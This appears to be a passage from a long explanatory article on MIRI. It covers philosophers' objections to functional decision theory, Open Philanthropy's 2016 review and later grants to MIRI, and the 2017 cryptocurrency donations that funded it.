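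Functional theory differs from both rivals on Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveler is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift in return for $1,000, to be paid in the city. The traveler values being rescued at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal agent gains nothing by paying. An evidential agent already knows that she is safe, so paying would only be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them to die. A functional agent compares the possible outputs of her decision function for the situation "safe in the city". If the output is to pay, she has a 99% chance of a rescue worth $999,000 after payment, or $989,010 on average. If the output is to refuse, she is rescued only when the driver makes a mistake, which gives an average of $10,000. She therefore pays, even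 though she is already safe.

A functional agent also resists some blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, can do $1,000,000 of damage, and targets only people who seem likely to pay. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so the functional agent refuses even after she receives the demand. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays.

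### Cheating Death in Damascus

Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented their companion paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published it in May 2020 as Levinstein and Soares (2020). The paper builds on an old story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted perfectly where he will be. If the man is a causal agent, the more confident he becomes that he will stay, the better fleeing looks to him, and vice versa.

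In a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, both choices are free and the man values his life at $1,000. A stranger offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets it decide, he has a 50% chance of escaping. A causal agent values buying the coin at $499. He treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city seems to offer him a 50% chance or better, worth $500 or more. He therefore declines the coin and dies. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would do this.

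They also add a third destination. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying there is worth $500, and surviving there −$1. Wherever Death is, going to a city would have been better than climbing, so a causal agent never climbs. He dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. A functional agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500.

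### Supposing the impossible

Functional decision theory tells an agent to consider each possible output in turn and suppose that her decision function gives it. But a mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so every supposition except the true one is a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general account of what would follow from such a supposition, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Their formula works only if someone supplies the graph G. Pearl had shown how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody had a comparable method for the wider kind of dependence that G must represent.

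A theory of logical uncertainty seemed likely to help, because it lets an agent treat her own output as an open question. Before she finishes calculating, she can ask how likely the opaque box is to be full given that her function outputs "one box", and how likely given that it outputs "both". She could then condition on the output instead of intervening on it. This requires sensible probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement, which logical inductors are not guaranteed to provide. In comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Demski wrote that logical induction had so far produced only a form of evidential reasoning, which matches functional decision theory in some problems but not in general.

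The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had made this point in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction, so if the function had a different output, the box would be both empty and full, and it would contain a round square. It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may keep the outputs for other problems fixed.

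The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, though himself a causal theorist, thinks the gap can be closed. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), he points out that people rarely know what their decision procedure is, so they can suppose that it recommends one box, whatever it is, without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had suggested something similar. The problem remains for an agent that is certain which function it runs, such as an AI system that can read its own source code. This case mattered most to MIRI, which wanted a decision theory for artificial agents. Kocurek argues that existing theories of impossible suppositions could handle it without breaking the laws of probability, but he leaves open which theory is best.

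Demski admitted that the difficulty would seem damning if any other theory could avoid it, but he doubted that one could. He argued that if physics is ultimately mathematics, an agent following causal decision theory who imagines a different physical act is also supposing something mathematically false. This argument depends on a contentious view of physics, and Demski did not expect others to agree readily.

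### Bombs, blackmail and Scottish boxes

Even with the gap closed, many philosophers would reject the theory's advice. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nothing like this will happen to her again. He thinks she would be insane to refuse. People who refuse may seldom receive such threats, but she has already received one and can no longer avoid being threatened.

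William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the point with a harsher case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb on the left only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note saying the prediction was "right". Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box and burn, because if her function's output were "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should, at a minimum, require someone who knows for certain what each option will bring to take the best one.

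Demski replied that one should judge a policy by the odds before the outcome is known. The policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and an agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost an excellent bet. This reply shows that the advice follows from a coherent standard, but it gives no reason to prefer that standard to MacAskill's once the agent can see the bomb, which is where they disagree. Another commenter conceded that an agent who cares only about herself should take the right box if the simulation also sees a bomb. She can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, and a simulation loses nothing either way. The commenter added that updateless theory has no room for that kind of selfishness.

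MacAskill also doubted that the theory recommends one-boxing as often as its supporters want. A predictor might base its predictions only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor doesn't run anyone's decision function, so an agent following the theory should apparently take both boxes. Demski was willing to accept this in some such cases. MacAskill answered that the theory then loses much of its appeal, since the intuition for taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor works.

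Intermediate cases also lie between a crude statistical sign and a full simulation, and the advice must switch somewhere among them. Demski found this unremarkable because, under any theory that maximizes expected value, a tiny change can alter which of two acts the theory recommends.

MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators compute the same thing, but if it means "negative", they compute different things. MacAskill sees only two physical objects and a choice of interpretation. Demski called this a big challenge but thought people need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms can suffer.

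### Does getting richer show rationality?

The main argument for functional decision theory is that agents who follow it get better outcomes. Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. They claim that functional agents do at least as well as their rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem.

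They couldn't define fairness precisely. Suppose, for example, that someone punishes everybody who makes the same choice as a copy of a certain functional agent. The punishment depends only on the choice, yet that agent always loses. Schwarz later proposed another case in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon fills the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, and leaves it empty for everyone else. Everybody should now take both boxes, but people committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem get $1,000, while those committed to two-boxing get $1,001,000. The 2017 paper had already ruled out such cases because they reward people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between his case and the ordinary one, since both predictors reward a disposition. There is a difference if the prediction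 in the ordinary problem depends on the agent's choice there, but causal theorists deny that it does.

Which agents do better also depends on whom one compares. Among people who can already see $1,000,000 in a transparent box, those who take both boxes do better. Functional agents do better on average across everyone who faces the predictor, because more of them see a full box. Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often have the higher average, but he prefers to compare people in the same situation. He also argues that the average doesn't always favor functional agents. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed functional theory in the same position. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so he has them and is miserable. A commenter objected that the story is inconsistent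 if every generation reasons identically. Schwarz replied that he had never assumed perfect correlation.

MacAskill would keep causal decision theory and use it to judge characters as well as acts, since becoming a person who keeps promises and resists threats can have excellent effects even if some of the resulting acts are irrational. Schwarz would instead change what agents want, because a causal agent who cares about her twin will cooperate, and a proud one will refuse blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange for a theory of rationality to advise people to stop following it. A causal agent who could rewrite her own reasoning would change how she responds to future predictions, but would still take both boxes if the prediction had already been made.

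The debate over Newcomb's problem continued in 2026. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging a theory by how a population would fare if everyone had to follow it, and offers a new rule that is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal theory by arguing that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, one should take both boxes. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, and if the simulation is conscious, the person can't know whether she is the simulation. Her choice may then cause the box to be full, so even a causal agent takes one box. This would remove part of the case for functional theory, though Neal still recommends defecting in the prisoner's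 dilemma.

### Few advocates

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote in 2017 that he was fairly sure MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance for philosophy. He noted that it had far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would expect of such an advance, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication. He based his view mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill published such objections within the next two years, so the second reason is now much weaker.

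Schwarz's account supports part of Dewey's explanation. He refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because serious problems remained after an earlier round of review. He found the paper significant but unclear, and complained that it ignored close predecessors, such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. He thought it could have been published after more work, and said it was not rejected because its authors were outside academia. But he also thinks the theory is wrong, which better communication would not change. The companion paper appeared in a leading peer-reviewed journal in 2020, but the theory seems to have won over few specialists. A critical blog post of June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, estimates that no more than a handful of academic decision theorists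 accept it.

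## Why did Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency donors fund MIRI?

Open Philanthropy, the largest institution to fund MIRI in these years, doubted the value of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In September 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year and published a long account of its doubts. MIRI was hard to judge because it worked outside academia, on questions that often belonged to no established field, and few people were clearly qualified to assess its answers.

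### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. It wanted to know what one more researcher might contribute, and to avoid older results that Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have helped to produce. MIRI sent five results. Two were "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on online learning with unbounded delays, the partial answers that led to logical induction. The third was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on another approach to logical uncertainty. The fourth was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem-proving software, and the fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

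Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote anonymous reviews. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Nick Beckstead (who led the investigation) and Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy's executive director).

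Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agent foundations agenda. It also concluded, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it could fund. It was tentative because some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

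Most of the reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers thought a supervised student would be much faster.

### What the reviewers praised and criticized

The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. Each version must then be able to check the next. Because of Gödel's theorems, a program can't simply prove that a successor's reasoning is sound if the successor uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a copy of a logic called HOL inside HOL itself, and used a series of assumptions that extremely large sets exist. If a statement can be proved inside the copy by assuming n such sets, then assuming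 n + 1 is enough to conclude outside the copy that the statement is true. This allows a chain of checkers of any chosen length, but not an endless one.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, MIRI's best received, estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any real self-updating program. One technical adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because future AI systems would probably not reason mainly by proving theorems. Another thought it about as promising as other safety proposals.

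"Inductive Coherence" fared worse. An external reviewer pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and that someone who must decide soon can't tell how close the current probability is to its final value. A technical adviser thought the definition had little to do with safety, because a reasoner can satisfy it while being certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct any mistake given more time. And a reasoner that misses many patterns could still be safe if it knows how unsure to be.

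One external reviewer of the online learning paper thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks, and found it almost self-defeating to study limited computing power by assuming unlimited computing power.

This second reviewer also found a gap in the proof. The argument compares forecasters on a selected sequence of predictions, and it requires that the records of earlier comparisons contain no information beyond what the forecasters had already observed. But the paper defined these records in a way that made them depend on the length of the whole sequence, which could depend on later outcomes. Taylor then wrote a clarification confirming that the records depend only on earlier observations, and MIRI added it to the paper. Soares conceded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized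 Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that the proof had been "a bit lax". He did not address a second objection, that the proof applied a bound for fixed quantities to a random one, but the reviewer had already suggested a fix.

### Soares's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviewers' opinions, with the warning that he hadn't thought about them very hard:

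| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two critical reviews |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favorable review |

He was roughly right about the first two papers and too pessimistic about the last. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the online learning result incorrect, and one reviewer nearly did.

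MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for long discussions. If so, the poor reviews are weaker evidence against MIRI, though not evidence in its favor. Yudkowsky had explained the reasoning in an email before the review. He thought that progress in AI safety mostly meant seeing problems clearly, and that any technique people eventually used would have a core so simple that reviewers would think they could have found it themselves. He took difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. By this standard, technical difficulty is a poor measure of MIRI's work, but Yudkowsky offered no other measure that an outsider could easily apply.

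Soares's most important replies concerned relevance. He agreed that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but argued that any general reasoner faces logical uncertainty and that logic is the main mathematical tool for stating the questions involved. He also argued that if a system's rules of thumb approximate a method that fails when it reasons about itself, the rules of thumb will probably fail too.

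Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about two other questions. He considered it much harder than the advisers did to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI was developed first. The reviews of individual papers could hardly settle either question.

### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because it doubted the research. It still had several reasons to give something. Few others had worked on the risks of advanced AI for as long as MIRI, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because traditional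 funders were unlikely to support the work.

Other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field, including some who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It also thought the new machine learning agenda might turn out better than the old one. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

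But Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and little practical experience of machine learning. It saw a case for giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that best signaled its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers, though it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It would probably renew the grant after one year, but MIRI would need a stronger case for renewal after two.

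### How bad was the review?

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but thought their criticisms were reasonable. A more heated discussion followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. One commenter read the review as damning. He could accept that MIRI's approach was a long shot, since a field benefits from variety, but he was troubled that experts had found so much of the work unimpressive. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, though, because the papers were only a selection.

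Soares answered that the two weaker papers had been poor choices for this kind of review. The proof in the online learning paper had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was identifying the problems the two papers address and noticing that their obvious solutions conflict. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy's staff that the papers revealed little about the quality of MIRI's work, but they understood him to mean only that the external reviews would reveal little. MIRI had also submitted a paper on game theory, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good external review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

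Soares blamed himself for other misunderstandings. Dewey had asked what specific failure an AI system would suffer if its designers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but later thought he should have said that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, a summary by Dewey showed that the two had misunderstood each other on many points.

The critic thought it more likely that the research was mistaken or not very good. He argued that MIRI could hardly hope for a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. This argument is stronger for Dewey, who remained unconvinced after 100 hours, than for Christiano, who was relatively optimistic. The critic also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable. He lost, and Shulman asked him to donate the money to MIRI.

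### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published an essay on highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's work that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes in advanced AI would be catastrophic. But he knew of no one who had used a complete theory of this kind to design or repair a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, an ideal agent based on Solomonoff's predictor. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much smaller benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm for the approach as evidence against it.

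Dewey gave about a 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. If they did a reasonable amount of other alignment research, his estimate fell to about 10%. He would not go as low as 1%, because he respected the judgment of MIRI's researchers.

Dewey was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. It wouldn't have to imitate people perfectly, since even a vague understanding of them is enough to know that they don't want it to kill anyone. It could also check with people when it was unsure. Dewey admitted that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done very little work on whether this approach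 would remain safe in systems much more capable than people.

Soares replied that designers could make early choices that seemed minor but later made a system very hard to align. He compared this to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He did not expect most serious flaws to cause a catastrophe, because the system would more likely fail to work or be so obviously misaligned that nobody would use it. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used, and he considered the theories of Bayes, Turing and Shannon better precedents for MIRI's work. His reply did not directly address Dewey's preferred alternative.

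The advisers' warning about deep learning looks well founded in 2026. Their 20 years are only half over, and deep learning already underlies all the leading AI systems, which write most of the code at the companies that build them. Developers train these systems on human writing and feedback, which is closer to what Dewey favored than to MIRI's approach. MIRI's theories have had no evident part in the systems' design. It is still unclear whether this kind of training can make much more capable systems safe.

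### The 2017 grant

Dewey thought some research like MIRI's deserved support because hardly anyone else would do it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. A few months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

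Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its technical advisers' opinions still left it skeptical.

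Open Philanthropy said it now had better grounds to believe that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm can support that claim even if most others disagree, though it would be a poor reason to think the research was probably valuable. Open Philanthropy added that it would not normally give a lab so much on this basis alone. But its other reasons for supporting MIRI still applied, and it was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI's approach because it had by then made several more grants in AI safety.

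According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant provided half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to use each year, on the condition that MIRI raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's income so that the organization would not depend on it too heavily.

### The cryptocurrency gifts

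This condition might have been hard to meet a year earlier. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reports that its autumn fundraiser raised $589,316 against a target of $750,000. The critic on the forum suspected that Open Philanthropy's review had discouraged donors, while MIRI's best guess was that they were waiting until the end of the year. Later figures support MIRI's guess. MIRI made up the shortfall by December 22, and its *2016 in review* (2017) puts December donations at about $430,000, more than in either of the previous two Decembers. Dewey and Beckstead may have helped by recommending MIRI to individual donors. MIRI's income for 2016 was $2,285,200, including Open Philanthropy's grant and $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist.

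Then cryptocurrency prices boomed. On May 30, 2017, MIRI received a surprise gift of $1.01 million in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and more large gifts followed in December.

| Donor | Month in 2017 | Value | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | May | $1.01 million | Ether |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | December | $763,970 | Ether |
| Christian Calderon, investor | December | $367,575 | Bitcoin |
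| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, poker players | December | $300,000 | Bitcoin |

MIRI published these figures when its year-end fundraiser closed, but its later review of the year lists $764,970 for Buterin and $295,899 for the poker players. The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625, twice its highest target, and 66% of this was in cryptocurrency. Over the whole year MIRI raised $5,849,500, more than two and a half times what it spent, and about 42% of this was in cryptocurrency. Even without the cryptocurrency, its income would have been about $3.4 million, roughly 50% more than in 2016.

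The donors' reasons are mostly unknown. The poker players had promised to match donations to any of ten organizations, including GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, so their money went to MIRI because other donors had chosen it. Buterin had a wider interest in the field. EA Forum's *Vitalik Buterin* lists a post on his view that existential risk researchers and cryptocurrency economics researchers should engage with each other, and an announcement of AI safety fellowships named after him. None of these donors is known to have commissioned a technical review, so their gifts are better evidence that they sympathized with MIRI's mission than that its mathematics was good.

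MIRI (2017) thought it unwise to count on such windfalls, but it later received more. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the anonymous donor of May 2017 gave another $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Buterin gave about $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy had made another grant in 2019.
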